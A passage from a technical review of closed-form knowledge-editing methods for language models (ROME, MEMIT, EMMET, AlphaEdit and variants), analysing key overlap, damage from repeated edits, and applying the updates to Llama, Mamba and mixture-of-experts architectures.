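*Knowledge in Superposition* attributes these overlaps to closely related knowledge. A simpler explanation may be that the names in each pair probably share their last token, since they end in the same letters or digits. GPT-J computes attention and the MLP in parallel in each block, so its first MLP layer receives only the token's embedding. Any two subjects with the same last token therefore have identical keys in that layer, whatever the model has learned about them.

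This would also explain why GPT-J's list drops from 1.00 straight to 0.13, the value for Windows 2000 and the Honda S2000. The researchers took the drop as a sign that larger models make finer distinctions. ROME normally edits GPT-J several layers higher, where attention has already brought in the rest of the name, so the pairs in the table may overlap much less there.

### A key that fits every wording

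Low overlap is desirable only for other subjects. An edit to Slovenia should also reach "Republic of Slovenia", so the keys for those two names should overlap strongly. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Keys to Robust Edits*, derive a condition for each case from a simplified model, in which the edited layer affects the prediction through a single attention layer:

- kₛᵀC⁻¹k\* ≥ β_min for every key kₛ that stands for the edited subject
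- |kₒᵀC⁻¹k\*| ≤ β_max for every unrelated key kₒ

The quantity on the left, which they call whitened similarity, is the numerator of p. Both limits are inversely proportional to the length of v\*. A longer value therefore extends the edit to more distant wordings, but it lowers, by the same factor, the overlap an unrelated key can have before the edit disturbs it. Under these assumptions, lengthening the value can't make up for a badly placed key.

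A key that meets the second condition is safe, but the condition is stricter than necessary. A key that exceeds the limit can still be safe if its share of e points in a direction that doesn't affect the answer.

Yan and colleagues measured both kinds of overlap at layer 5 of Llama 2 7B. For 100 CounterFact facts, they compared each subject's key before and after changing the text in three ways. Rephrasing the subject or shuffling its tokens generally reduced p from 1 to below 0.4, sometimes to the level of random keys. Prepending 512 tokens of unrelated text left p between 0.2 and 0.9.

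ROME edits still succeeded on 89.8% of prompts with the long text in front and on about 62% with a rephrased subject, so a fraction of e is often enough to produce the new answer. The same should hold for unrelated subjects, so an accidental overlap of a few tenths could well change an answer. The exact threshold is unclear because the study reports overlaps and success rates separately.

Yan and colleagues looked for accidental overlaps by searching about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text for the keys most similar to each subject's. The closest match for Michael Jordan was the token "Kobe" in a sentence about career assists (whitened similarity 3,899), and the closest for the BMW Z3 was the end of a passage about a Toyota Celica (3,570).

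Dividing these scores by the subject's similarity to itself gives p. When C is an average over keys, that similarity averages 11,008, the number of entries in a Llama 2 7B key. If Jordan's key is typical, "Kobe" has a p of about 0.35. Yan and colleagues conclude that editing Jordan would affect Kobe Bryant. However, the overlap they found is at "Kobe", and the model mostly gathers facts about a person at the last token of the name. They also selected the closest matches from a huge sample, so such overlaps may be rare in ordinary text.

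### Moving the keys

Since a model's own keys don't meet both conditions, Yan and colleagues propose changing them before they reach W. Their Robust Edit Pathway (REP) adds a small network to the layer:

k̂ = k + g(k) f(k)

The function f computes a shift, and the gate g determines whether to apply it. For each edit, the network is trained for ten steps to increase the whitened similarity between k\* and the keys of rephrased subjects. The objective rescales the shifted keys to a fixed length, because the network otherwise improved its score by making them longer. A second term keeps k\* itself in place.

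The table shows results for single ROME edits from CounterFact, in percentages, before and after adding REP. For each subject, half of the rephrasings were used in training and half were new.

| Model | Rephrasings used in training | New rephrasings | Related facts kept intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.0 → 88.0 | 62.6 → 75.5 | 96.1 → 94.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 71.1 → 95.5 | 71.8 → 84.8 | 94.1 → 92.8 |
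| Qwen2 7B | 63.2 → 81.0 | 62.7 → 75.6 | 95.6 → 91.0 |

The gain on new rephrasings, about 13 points in all three models, is the fairest estimate of how much the method helps. The paper's headline figure of 66.4 points comes from a different editor and from shuffled subjects that were part of the training. Shuffled subjects are also unrealistic, since people don't write "ia Sloven" when they ask about Slovenia.

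The paper's introduction gives the loss of locality as below 1.6 points, which is true for Llama 2 but not for Qwen2, where ROME lost 4.6 points, MEMIT 8.5 and EMMET, a later least-squares editor, 16.1. Pulling more wordings towards k\* apparently moves some unrelated keys towards it too. The network also remains a separate part of the model, like the gates in ALOE, because its nonlinear correction can't be merged into W.

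### How far the value has to move

Overlap between keys can't explain why two edits to the same subject do different amounts of damage, because p is the same for both. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) studied this in a small artificial world in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*. They arranged 2,048 entities in three different rings, defined relations such as "two steps clockwise in ring I", and trained a two-layer transformer on random walks through these relations. Before editing, the model recalled 94% to 99% of the facts, depending on the ring, and its internal vectors for the entities also formed rings.

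They used ROME to replace correct neighbours with wrong ones at various distances along the ring. To measure the damage to the geometry, they compared the distances between the vectors of all pairs of entities before and after the edit:

R = ‖D_after − D_before‖ / ‖D_before‖

Here D is the table of all these distances, and R is zero if none of them changes. The accuracy column below covers relations the editor was supposed to preserve.

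| Distance between old and new answer | R | Change in recall, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1.8 | −1.9 |
| 2 steps | 20.8 | −66.7 |
| 3 steps | 25.3 | −75.5 |

Nishi and colleagues call this damage representation shattering. In one series of edits, they changed the same fact to increasingly distant answers, and the damage grew with the distance. The subject's key was the same each time, so the difference must come from e. Moving the answer further along the ring presumably takes a longer e, and the edit adds a share of e to the output for every overlapping key.

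Even edits that corrected mistakes lowered recall by about 22 points on average. Across these edits, R correlated strongly with the loss of accuracy (r² = 0.905). Nishi and colleagues regard this as strong evidence that the distorted geometry causes the loss, but they don't claim proof. A single oversized disturbance could instead cause both the distortion and the loss.

The toy model exaggerates the problem in at least two ways. First, its running vector has only 24 entries for 2,048 entities. If its MLP uses the standard fourfold expansion, evenly spread overlaps would be around 0.1, roughly eleven times the figure calculated above for GPT-2 XL. Second, an R above 20 means distances between entities grew at least about twentyfold, which looks more like a disabling edit than an ordinary one. The search for v\* may have produced unusually long values because it ran for up to 500 steps, compared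 with 20 in the original ROME settings.

A test on Llama 3 8B Instruct gave a similar but milder result. The model's vectors for the twelve months also form a ring. Nishi and colleagues used MEMIT to insert 36 false statements about which month comes eight, nine or ten months after another, each wrong by one, two or three months. Larger errors deformed the ring more and lowered the model's score further on a general reasoning benchmark. Because these edits contradict the calendar itself, some damage to the ring is expected. The test doesn't show that editing the location of one landmark would deform a comparable structure.

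### A claimed limit of 13 edits

In May 2026, a doctoral thesis claimed that superposition puts a hard limit on editing. Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, considers n keys of length 1 in d dimensions, with α = n/d above 1. The thesis assumes that the keys are nearly orthogonal, so that no two of them have an overlap larger than c/√d. It then states that an edit that moves one value by e must disturb the other keys by an average of at least

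(c/√d) (1 − 1/α) ‖e‖

Adding up this disturbance over successive edits gives the number of edits a model can take before it exceeds a tolerance τ:

K\* = τ√d / (cη(1 − 1/α))

where η is the average size of an edit. For Llama 2 7B, with d = 4,096, α = 2.1, c = 1.10, η = 0.87 and τ = 0.1, the limit is about 13.

The claim that some interference is unavoidable holds without assuming random keys, because it follows from the sum of the values of L. For d = 4,096 and α = 2.1, that calculation gives a typical p of about 0.011, close to the thesis's 0.009. The size of the average disturbance is less certain, because the assumption sets an upper limit on overlaps, while the theorem needs a lower limit, which the proof gets by treating the keys as random Gaussian vectors. The proof also starts from the update that changes the weights least, and doesn't show how much ROME's use of C would reduce the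 disturbance. "Perfect generalisation" in the theorem means only that the edit works for its own key, which is usually called efficacy.

Real keys don't fit the assumption, which would cap every overlap in Llama 2 7B at 1.10/64, or about 0.017. Yan and colleagues' matches in that model are probably far above this, and *Knowledge in Superposition* found long tails in every model it examined. The thesis also takes its value of c from an analysis of features found by sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal vectors into separate components. Those features need not behave like the keys of subjects. With a long tail, an edit can leave most facts nearly untouched and overwrite a few, so the damage depends heavily on which subject someone edits.

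Overlaps of 0.01 also probably don't change many answers on their own. A disturbance changes the answer only if it closes the gap between the top two tokens, and a single ROME edit lowered GPT-2 XL's neighborhood score by less than three points in 2022. Many small disturbances could still matter together, but the limit of 13 edits rests on a questionable step. The proof treats the disturbances from different edits as independent, with a combined variance proportional to the number of edits. Their typical combined size would then grow only with the square root of that number. With the thesis's variance and constants, it would reach the tolerance after about 85 edits. It could reach the tolerance after 13 only if the disturbances pointed in much the same direction.

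Guo tested the limit by repeatedly editing Llama 2 7B and checking whether it retained 5,000 facts from TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The table gives the percentage retained.

| Number of edits | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.1 | 99.4 |
| 5 | 96.2 | 97.8 |
| 10 | 90.8 | 94.7 |
| 15 | 84.1 | 90.4 |
| 25 | 74.3 | 83.7 |
| 50 | 58.1 | 72.9 |

This is a serious loss after few edits, but it is gradual, with no sudden drop near 13 edits. Guo compares the prediction with the point where retention falls below 90%, which is around 11 edits for ROME in the table. For MEMIT, the predicted limit is 38 edits. Guo writes that retention stays above 90% until about 25 edits, but in the table it is down to 83.7% by then. Guo also calibrated τ on TriviaQA retention, and values between 0.05 and 0.15 would put the predicted limit anywhere from 6 to 19 edits. The close match for Llama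 2 is therefore weak evidence for the theory. Predictions for smaller models are a better test, and Guo reports limits of about 5 edits for GPT-2 Small and 9 for Pythia 1.4B, in line with the formula.

Guo presents the limit as a guideline for the average case and accepts that some sequences of edits will exceed it harmlessly. Other experiments suggest that the limit depends strongly on what counts as failure. The repaired r-ROME still had an efficacy of about 98% after 5,000 edits to GPT-J, although its neighborhood score was 21 points lower than when the edits were made separately. That lenient score could miss much of the loss that TriviaQA detects. Methods that project updates away from protected keys also let users choose which facts to spare, even though they can't make every overlap zero.

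## Related least-squares updates: soft constraints, several keys and protected directions, 2022 to 2026

ROME installs the new pair exactly, even if that greatly disturbs the stored keys. Later closed-form editors find keys and values in much the same way but solve a different problem for Δ. MEMIT makes the edit less exact to reduce the disturbance, EMMET installs several pairs exactly at once, and AlphaEdit restricts the change to directions that stored keys hardly use. For a single edit, EMMET's update is identical to ROME's, and MEMIT's is ROME's multiplied by a number below 1.

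### A penalty in place of the exact condition

ROME minimises ‖ΔK‖², the total squared disturbance of the stored keys K, under the condition Ŵk\* = v\*. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* drops the condition and penalises any shortfall instead. For one edit, MEMIT minimises

λ‖ΔK‖² + ‖Δk\* − e‖²

where λ is the weight on preserving the old pairs. Setting the derivative with respect to Δ to zero gives

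λΔC = (e − Δk\*)k\*ᵀ

Multiplying on the right by C⁻¹k\*, and writing s for k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*, gives λΔk\* = s(e − Δk\*). The edit therefore moves the output for k\* by

Δk\* = e · s / (λ + s)

Putting this back into the equation above gives the whole update:

Δ = e(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (λ + s)

ROME's formula has s where this one has λ + s, so MEMIT's update is ROME's multiplied by s/(λ + s).

In the two-dimensional example, C = diag(4, 1), k\* = (1, 1) and e = (0, 2), so s = 1.25. With λ = 1, the factor is 1.25/2.25, or 0.56. The second output rises by 1.11 instead of the intended 2, and the total squared disturbance of the five stored keys falls from 3.2 to 0.99.

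Since the factor applies to the whole matrix, it shrinks the wanted change and every unwanted one in the same proportion. The overlap p between the edited key and any other key therefore has the same effect as before, relative to the size of the edit. For a single edit, λ only controls the edit's size, and shortening e in ROME would give the same result.

The penalty makes the formula safer. C⁻¹ is positive definite, so s is positive for any nonzero key, and the denominator, λ + s, is always larger than λ. The denominator could still be zero, however, with the two mixed keys in ROME's released code.

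A very short key also shows the difference. If k\* shrinks to a tenth of its length and e stays the same, ROME's update becomes ten times as large. In the example, MEMIT's factor drops to 1.2%, so the edit fails but does little harm. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, derive a general limit, which in the present notation is

‖Δ‖ ≤ ‖e‖ / (2√(λc))

where c is the smallest eigenvalue of C. The limit is 1 in the example. MEMIT's update has length 0.92, and ROME's has length 1.65. This fits the finding by Gupta and colleagues in January 2024 that MEMIT had no disabling edits. They also found its efficacy below 100% where ROME's was 100%, as one would expect from a soft constraint.

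### How much the penalty matters in practice

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, by Gupta and colleagues, compares the two objectives directly. MEMIT normally spreads an edit over several layers, so they restricted it to one layer and compared it with r-ROME, the repaired version of ROME, on single edits to 1,000 CounterFact facts. Paraphrase magnitude in the table follows Meng and colleagues' definition, which is the average difference in percentage points between the new answer's probability and the old one's.

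| Model | Method | Paraphrase score | Paraphrase magnitude | Neighborhood score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 97.90 | 71.74 | 75.31 |
| | MEMIT | 97.85 | 71.74 | 75.21 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 97.25 | 73.65 | 81.94 |
| | MEMIT | 97.05 | 72.25 | 82.06 |
| Llama 2 7B | ROME | 96.70 | 68.65 | 80.79 |
| | MEMIT | 91.70 | 57.80 | 82.83 |

The methods perform almost the same on the GPT models. On Llama 2, MEMIT loses 11 points of paraphrase magnitude and gains 2 points of neighborhood score, which is what a weaker version of the same edit would produce. The gap disappeared when the researchers spread the edits over several layers.

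The close match on GPT-2 XL is a little surprising. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gives λ as 20,000 for this model, following MEMIT's configuration. Such a large weight makes sense only if C is an average over keys, and then s averages 6,400 over the sampled keys. An edit whose key had this average s would receive 6,400/26,400 of the residual, or 24%. Either subject keys have much larger values of s than ordinary keys, or a fraction of the residual is often enough. We can't tell which from the neighborhood score, because Liu, Xu and colleagues found that it hardly changes with λ.

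### Several exact conditions at once

To edit several facts together, put their keys side by side as the columns of K_E and their new values as the columns of V_E. The residuals are then the columns of R = V_E − WK_E. MEMIT's solution becomes

Δ = RK_Eᵀ(λC + K_EK_Eᵀ)⁻¹

Gupta and colleagues' own editor, EMMET, instead minimises ‖ΔK‖² under the condition that every new pair holds exactly. The derivation is the same as for ROME, with one column of multipliers per fact, and gives

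Δ = RD⁻¹K_EᵀC⁻¹, where D = K_EᵀC⁻¹K_E

D is a small square matrix with one row and one column per edit. Each entry is the whitened overlap of two edited keys, and for a single edit D equals s.

MEMIT's formula can take the same shape. An identity in the appendix by Liu and colleagues turns it into

Δ = R(D + λI)⁻¹K_EᵀC⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. So MEMIT is EMMET with λ added to the diagonal of D.

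Gupta and colleagues report that D is invertible in practice but often ill-conditioned, meaning its largest eigenvalue is many times its smallest, which amplifies small numerical errors. They therefore add 0.1 to its diagonal. By the identity above, this turns EMMET into MEMIT with λ = 0.1, so the constraints no longer hold exactly.

That also explains a result in their appendix. When they varied the weight on preservation, both methods reached the same peak performance, but EMMET needed a larger weight. They attribute this to EMMET's stronger constraint. With exact constraints, however, the weight would cancel out of the formula and have no effect. If the weight w multiplies C, EMMET with 0.1 on the diagonal equals MEMIT with λ = 0.1w, so EMMET should peak at ten times MEMIT's weight.

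The same point weakens one of the paper's conclusions. Gupta and colleagues had hoped that exact constraints would do less damage to a model's other abilities. They edited Llama 2 7B five times with batches of 256 facts and found that both methods lowered its performance on four language tasks by similar amounts. They conclude that a stronger constraint doesn't make editing more accurate, and suggest that exactness doesn't help when the key is only an average over texts. The second idea is plausible, but the experiment compared two soft constraints, so it doesn't show what an exact one would do.

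### Two facts about one subject

Exact constraints are most dangerous when two edited keys nearly coincide, as they do when both facts are about the same subject. Suppose one edit has the key (1, 1) and should change the output by (0, 2), while another has the key (1, 1.1) and should change it by (2, 0). With the same C as before,

D = [[1.25, 1.35], [1.35, 1.46]]

and its larger eigenvalue is about 2,900 times the smaller one. The two methods give very different updates:

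| | Change for (1, 1) | Change for (1, 1.1) | Disturbance of the stored keys, squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted | (0, 2) | (2, 0) | 0 |
| EMMET, exact | (0, 2) | (2, 0) | 4,336 |
| MEMIT, λ = 1 | (0.73, 0.67) | (0.79, 0.73) | 0.79 |

EMMET must map two nearly equal keys to very different outputs, so it magnifies the small difference between the keys. Its update is [[−20, 20], [22, −20]], which would ruin a real layer. MEMIT barely changes the outputs for the stored keys, but it gives both new facts nearly the same output, a blend of the two. If the two facts had identical keys, no matrix could satisfy both conditions, so EMMET's formula would have no solution.

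Dong, Shen and Xia (2025), in *MEMIT-Merge*, measured this conflict with two sets of 100 false facts. One set is entirely about "John Smith". The other has the same relations and objects, but a different subject for each fact. MEMIT's success rate hardly changed with the number of facts edited together when the subjects differed, but with a shared subject it fell sharply at two facts and was below 50% at ten.

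In another test on a small Qwen model, Dong and colleagues used sentence templates to vary the distance between keys in a batch. Success fell as the keys got closer together, so the conflict doesn't require identical keys.

MEMIT-Merge addresses this by merging the values, leaving the least-squares step unchanged. For each subject, it minimises the sum of the new facts' losses to search for one vector that makes the model answer them all correctly. The conflicting pairs then become one key with one value. The table shows efficacy, in percent, for all 100 facts at once.

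| Model | MEMIT, different subjects | MEMIT, one subject | MEMIT-Merge, one subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 100 | 30 | 55 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99 | 31 | 67 |
| GPT-J | 100 | 27 | 51 |
| Llama 3 8B | 99 | 38 | 71 |

The abstract's figure of over 90% is for batch sizes at which MEMIT still succeeds about half the time. Adding a hundred new facts about one person is an extreme test, and updating someone's job, employer and city would be closer to the easier case. MEMIT-Merge remains weak on paraphrases, reaching only 32% to 44% in the one-subject test.

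The method is also relevant to bleedover because it shows that gradient descent can find one vector from which later layers produce different answers to different questions about a subject, provided the loss includes those questions.

### Keeping the update out of used directions

MEMIT and EMMET both use C⁻¹ to steer the update towards directions in which stored keys have small components. AlphaEdit instead blocks some directions entirely and leaves the rest unprotected.

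Fang and colleagues start from the eigenvectors of C, which are directions at right angles to one another. The eigenvalue of each one measures how strongly the stored keys use that direction. They discard every eigenvector with an eigenvalue above 0.01 and put the remaining ones into a matrix U as columns. The projection

P = UUᵀ

then removes the forbidden part of any key and keeps the rest. If every kept eigenvalue were exactly zero, an update of the form ΔP would change nothing for the stored keys, because PK would be zero. With preservation taken care of, the objective for a single edit needs only the error on the new pair and a penalty on the size of the update:

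‖ΔPk\* − e‖² + ‖ΔP‖²

Their solution then simplifies to

ΔP = e(Pk\*)ᵀ / (1 + q), where q = ‖Pk\*‖²

and the output for k\* moves by q/(1 + q) of the residual. The form is the same as MEMIT's, with Pk\* in place of C⁻¹k\* and q in place of s. (When edits come in sequence, AlphaEdit adds a term that protects the keys of earlier ones.)

In the two-dimensional example, the eigenvalues are 4 and 1. A threshold of 0.01 would forbid both directions and make any edit impossible, so we use 2. Then P = diag(0, 1), and only the second entry of a key can trigger the edit. The table compares the usual key (1, 1) with the key (1, 0.1), which lies almost entirely in the forbidden direction. The wanted change in the second output is 2 for both keys, and the disturbance is again the squared total over the five stored keys.

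| Method | Change for (1, 1) | Disturbance | Change for (1, 0.1) | Disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 2.00 | 3.20 | 2.00 | 15.4 |
| MEMIT, λ = 1 | 1.11 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| AlphaEdit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| AlphaEdit without the size penalty | 2.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 400 |

AlphaEdit never disturbs the stored key (1, 0), whichever key it edits, so all the disturbance falls on (0, 1). The key (1, 0.1) points almost entirely in the protected direction, so editing it moves the output by only 1% of the intended change. Removing the size penalty produces the full change, but the edit then does 26 times as much damage as ROME's.

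Subject keys in real models seem to have large enough components outside the protected directions for edits to work. AlphaEdit's efficacy on CounterFact was about 99% or higher in all three models that Fang and colleagues tested, and Suresh and Hariharan (2026) confirmed this in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*. Both results come from runs of 2,000 edits spread over several layers, so they are weak evidence about a single update to one layer. Suresh and Hariharan also saw performance decline after about 5,000 edits.

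Fang and colleagues' proof that edits preserve stored knowledge requires eigenvalues of exactly zero, which they note rarely occur in practice. When eigenvalues below a threshold are treated as zero instead, stored keys still have small components in the permitted directions, so the edit slightly changes the outputs for those keys.

If C is an average over keys, the formula implies that AlphaEdit's typical (root-mean-square) disturbance of a sampled key is at most roughly 5% of the residual. The corresponding figure for an exact ROME edit to GPT-2 XL with an average key is 1/√6400, or 1.25%. AlphaEdit may do much better than its limit, but the limit alone doesn't show that it is safer than ROME. The result also depends on the scale of C, which cancels out of ROME's formula. A threshold of 0.01 is far stricter for a sum over 100,000 keys than for their average.

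ROME and MEMIT both explicitly minimise the disturbance of stored keys, and differ from AlphaEdit in how they weigh it. Suresh and Hariharan mistakenly write that preservation in ROME and MEMIT is only a by-product of the optimization, because they write both formulas without C.

### One objective with two weights

Liu and colleagues put the four methods into a single objective:

λ₁‖ΔK_E − R‖² + λ₂‖ΔK‖²

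As λ₁ grows without limit, the new pairs must hold exactly, and the solution becomes EMMET's, or ROME's if there is only one edit. As λ₂ grows without limit, the update must leave the outputs for all stored keys unchanged, which leads to AlphaEdit. Ordinary MEMIT has λ₁ = 1 and a finite λ₂. The table therefore lists constraints for ROME and EMMET but none for MEMIT.

| Method | Minimises | Condition | Solution | Main weakness |
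|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | ‖ΔK‖² | Δk\* = e | e(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / s | One fact at a time, installed at any cost |
| MEMIT | λ‖ΔK‖² + ‖ΔK_E − R‖² | None | RK_Eᵀ(λC + K_EK_Eᵀ)⁻¹ | Edits can fall short, and facts about one subject blend |
| EMMET | ‖ΔK‖² | ΔK_E = R | RD⁻¹K_EᵀC⁻¹ | Very large updates when keys nearly coincide |
| AlphaEdit | ‖ΔK_E − R‖² + ‖Δ‖² | Δ = ΔP | RK_EᵀP(K_EK_EᵀP + I)⁻¹ | Weak edits when a key lies in forbidden directions |

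Only the ratio λ₂/λ₁ affects the solution, because multiplying λ₁ and λ₂ by the same number leaves the best Δ unchanged. This ratio therefore orders the methods, from exact editing at zero to exact preservation at infinity.

AlphaEdit fits on that line only with a qualification, because when C is invertible, the MEMIT factor s/(λ + s) goes to zero as λ grows, and the limit is no edit at all. Liu and colleagues get a useful limit by assuming that the stored keys are linearly independent. In GPT-2 XL, at most 6,400 keys can be linearly independent, but editors typically sample 100,000. In practice, AlphaEdit makes an edit possible by treating eigenvalues below a threshold as zero. It also keeps a penalty on the size of the update, which the pure limit lacks.

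Liu and colleagues' main result is that a suitable update rule, applied to edits one at a time, gives exactly the same matrix as solving for all the edits so far in one batch. The rule keeps a running version of λ₁K_EK_Eᵀ + λ₂C and, for each new fact, corrects for what earlier edits already do to its key. The equivalence requires keys and residuals computed from the original model, and it holds only for edits to a single layer or to layers with independent objectives. Ordinary MEMIT changes several layers in turn, and each change alters the keys and residuals of the next, so editing one fact at a time can give a different result from the batch solution.

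Matching the batch solution isn't always desirable. If an editor changes the same fact twice, for instance because a company has replaced its chief executive twice, the batch objective contains two values for one key, and its solution blends them. To avoid this, the editor would have to subtract the outdated pair from the running sums before adding the new one.

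## Applying the update to Llama, Mamba and mixture-of-experts models, 2023 to 2026

The formulas in ROME, MEMIT, EMMET and AlphaEdit use a matrix, its inputs and its outputs, so they don't require the matrix to be in an MLP layer or the model to be a transformer. To edit a fact in another architecture, an editor needs a linear map whose input identifies the subject and whose output affects the prediction.

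The edited matrix's input should be nearly the same whenever a text names the Space Needle, and different when it names another landmark. The matrix's output has to enter the computation early enough for the model to carry it to the end of the prompt. The update also needs C and v\*, which are easy to compute in any neural language model. The keys for C come from running text through the model, and v\* is computed using gradients.

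### Llama and Qwen: the gated MLP

GPT-2's MLP layer expands its input with one matrix. The MLP layers of Llama and Qwen models use two matrices of equal size and multiply the results:

k = σ(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x),  v = W_down k

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. If the gate gives (2, 0) and the up-projection gives (−3, 5), the key is (−6, 0). A zero in the gate makes the matching entry of the key zero, whatever the up-projection gives.

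All the nonlinear steps still come before the key is complete, so W_down replaces W_proj and the formula for Δ stays the same. Only the sizes differ. In Llama 2 7B, a key has 11,008 entries, W_down has 45 million and C has 121 million. *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* (Maksimov, Aletov and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same view of the gated layer.

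Yan and colleagues edit low layers in Llama models, as does *Moir*, whereas ROME usually edits a layer more than a third of the way up GPT-2 XL.

Tests by Jeong and colleagues showed that single ROME edits work about as well in Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B as in GPT-J. Problems begin when a model is edited repeatedly.

In *Navigating the Dual Facets*, Lin, Beigi and colleagues (2024) edited Llama 2 7B with up to 100 zsRE facts, one after another. They tested whether the model gave the new answer immediately after each edit, whether it still gave the answers from all edits so far, and how well it did on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, reading, languages and coding. The unedited model averages 32.7% on the benchmarks.

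| Method | Edits so far | Right after each edit | All edits so far | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 10 | 93.0 | 66.7 | 32.6 |
| | 20 | 90.3 | 53.3 | 26.8 |
| | 100 | 93.3 | 52.3 | 18.3 |
| MEMIT | 10 | 86.4 | 87.0 | 32.6 |
| | 20 | 88.3 | 22.4 | 20.3 |
| | 100 | 87.7 | 0.1 | 3.1 |

New edits keep succeeding even when the model can do almost nothing else, so someone who checks only the latest fact would not notice a problem. MEMIT ends up far worse than ROME here, the reverse of what Guo found on the same model with TriviaQA. MEMIT, ROME and MEND all got much worse between the tenth and twentieth edits. If Lin and colleagues used the same order of facts each time, a few harmful facts in that stretch could be responsible, and another sample might give different results.

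The 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 declined less on coding and on questions in other languages, but not on knowledge questions. Instruction tuning reduced the decline on knowledge questions, but not on coding or other languages. Lin and colleagues also found less damage when they edited deeper layers or more facts at a time. None of these choices prevented the decline. GRACE, which stores edits in a separate codebook instead of changing the weights, kept every benchmark score the same after 100 edits, but the model then answered only 30.2% of reworded questions correctly.

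Limited hardware also keeps some tests on Llama small. Ripa and Davies, whose GPU had 40 GB of memory, tested only ROME on Llama 2 7B.

### Mamba: one block in place of attention and MLP

Mamba is a state-space model that carries a state forward and updates it at each token instead of attending to all earlier tokens. The computation needed to read a text therefore grows only in proportion to its length. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) applied ROME to Mamba-2.8b, then the largest Mamba model.

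Every layer of Mamba consists of the same kind of block, which has three projection matrices:

a = W_a h
s = state-space step(convolution of a over this token and earlier ones)
g = SiLU(W_g h)
o = W_o (s ⊙ g)

Here h is the running vector, and the block adds o to it. SiLU is a smooth function much like GELU. (The convolution's output also goes through a SiLU before the state-space step.)

The last line has the same form as the gated MLP, with s ⊙ g as the key and W_o as the down-projection. But s also contains information from earlier tokens, so a single block both moves information between tokens and transforms it. This leaves three candidate weight matrices to edit. In the table, d is the length of the running vector.

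| Matrix | Length of its key | Where its output goes |
|---|---|---|
| W_a | d | Into the convolution and the state, and from there to this token and later ones |
| W_g | d | Through SiLU into the gate for this token |
| W_o | 2d | Directly into the running vector |

The keys of W_a and W_g have half as many dimensions as those of W_o. All else being equal, keys with fewer dimensions typically overlap more, which makes it harder to keep subjects apart.

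### Tracing and editing in Mamba

To see which of the three matters for recall, Sen Sharma and colleagues adapted causal tracing. They replaced the subject instead of adding noise, so the clean prompt might be "Michael Jordan professionally played" and the corrupted one would have Pelé in his place. The answer then changes from basketball to soccer. They copied vectors from the clean run into the corrupted run and measured how much of the original answer's probability came back:

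IE = (P_restored − P_corrupted) / (P_clean − P_corrupted)

A value of 1 means complete recovery. Swapping names has the advantage that the model processes only natural text, while strong noise can produce activations that no real text would.

Across 400 facts, the running vector mattered in the same two places as in GPT models: at the subject's last token in the early and middle layers, and at the end of the prompt in the late layers. Restoring the vector at the end of the prompt had a negligible effect up to layer 46, but fully restored the answer after that layer.

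Tracing did not identify a single matrix, however. In Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size, the MLP outputs matter at the subject but not at the end of the prompt. No part of the Mamba block showed this pattern. The vector s mattered only at the end, as attention does in transformers. The vector o mattered in both places, and g had a very weak effect, mainly at the subject.

The researchers then restored the running vector at the subject while holding s, g or o at its corrupted value. Holding o did the most damage, followed by g and then s. Part of this ranking is expected, because o is computed from s and g. They tried to isolate W_o by subtracting the effects of s and g from that of o, and a clear effect remained at the subject. That calculation assumes the effects are additive, which is doubtful because the block multiplies s by g.

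So they edited each of the three matrices, W_a, W_g and W_o, in layer after layer, using the first 2,000 CounterFact records. They report the scores only as curves. Editing any of the three gave high overall scores across a range of early to middle layers. W_o was the best choice, with better generalization than the others and competitive specificity. W_g also worked, but its efficacy and generalization dropped suddenly at some middle layers. Edits to W_a generalized poorly in the early layers.

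For W_g and W_o, generalization and the overall score fell after about layer 43. The researchers conclude that W_o can be edited over a range of layers, much like the down-projection in Pythia and GPT models. In GPT-J, Hase and colleagues saw ROME's success on the edit prompt break down only at the last layer they tested. The usable range may therefore end earlier in Mamba, although the two studies use different measures.

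Sen Sharma and colleagues also compared how the two models extract a fact from the subject's vector. They replaced the rest of the computation with a linear function estimated from five examples per relation. The linear function gave the right answer for more than half of the facts in 10 of 26 relations in Mamba and 11 of 26 in Pythia. In both models it failed for relations with many possible answers.

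### The experiment that did not transfer

Geva and colleagues had followed facts through GPT models by blocking attention from one chosen token to another, which takes a single change to a transformer's attention scores. Mamba has no attention scores to change. Its convolution covers four tokens, so information from "Needle" also enters the vectors of the next three tokens, and the SiLU after the convolution makes it hard to calculate how much to subtract from each. Subtracting only the token's direct contribution often left the model still able to use that token.

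They settled for a less precise method that hides a token from all later tokens at once. Taking one token at a time, they replaced its vector a in ten neighbouring layers with the average of a over 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text.

Blocking the words that express the relation, in the early-to-middle layers, lowered the right answer's probability by up to 50%. Blocking the subject did harm both in the earliest layers, where the model puts the parts of the name together, and in layers 43 to 48. This second range probably explains why edits stop working where they do, because a change at the subject comes too late once the model has passed the subject's information on to later tokens.

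Information about the relation moves first and information about the subject later, the same order Geva and colleagues saw in GPT models. But because the method hides a token from all later tokens, it can't show whether information about the subject reaches the last token of the prompt directly or through the words in between.

### Mixture-of-experts models: several keys for one subject

In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, each MoE layer holds many MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token, so the model can have many more weights than it uses at once. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer and uses 8 for each token, so about 3.3 billion of its 30 billion weights are active. GPT-OSS-20B has 32 experts per layer and uses 4.

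The layer's output is a weighted sum over experts:

v = g₁W₁k₁ + g₂W₂k₂ + …

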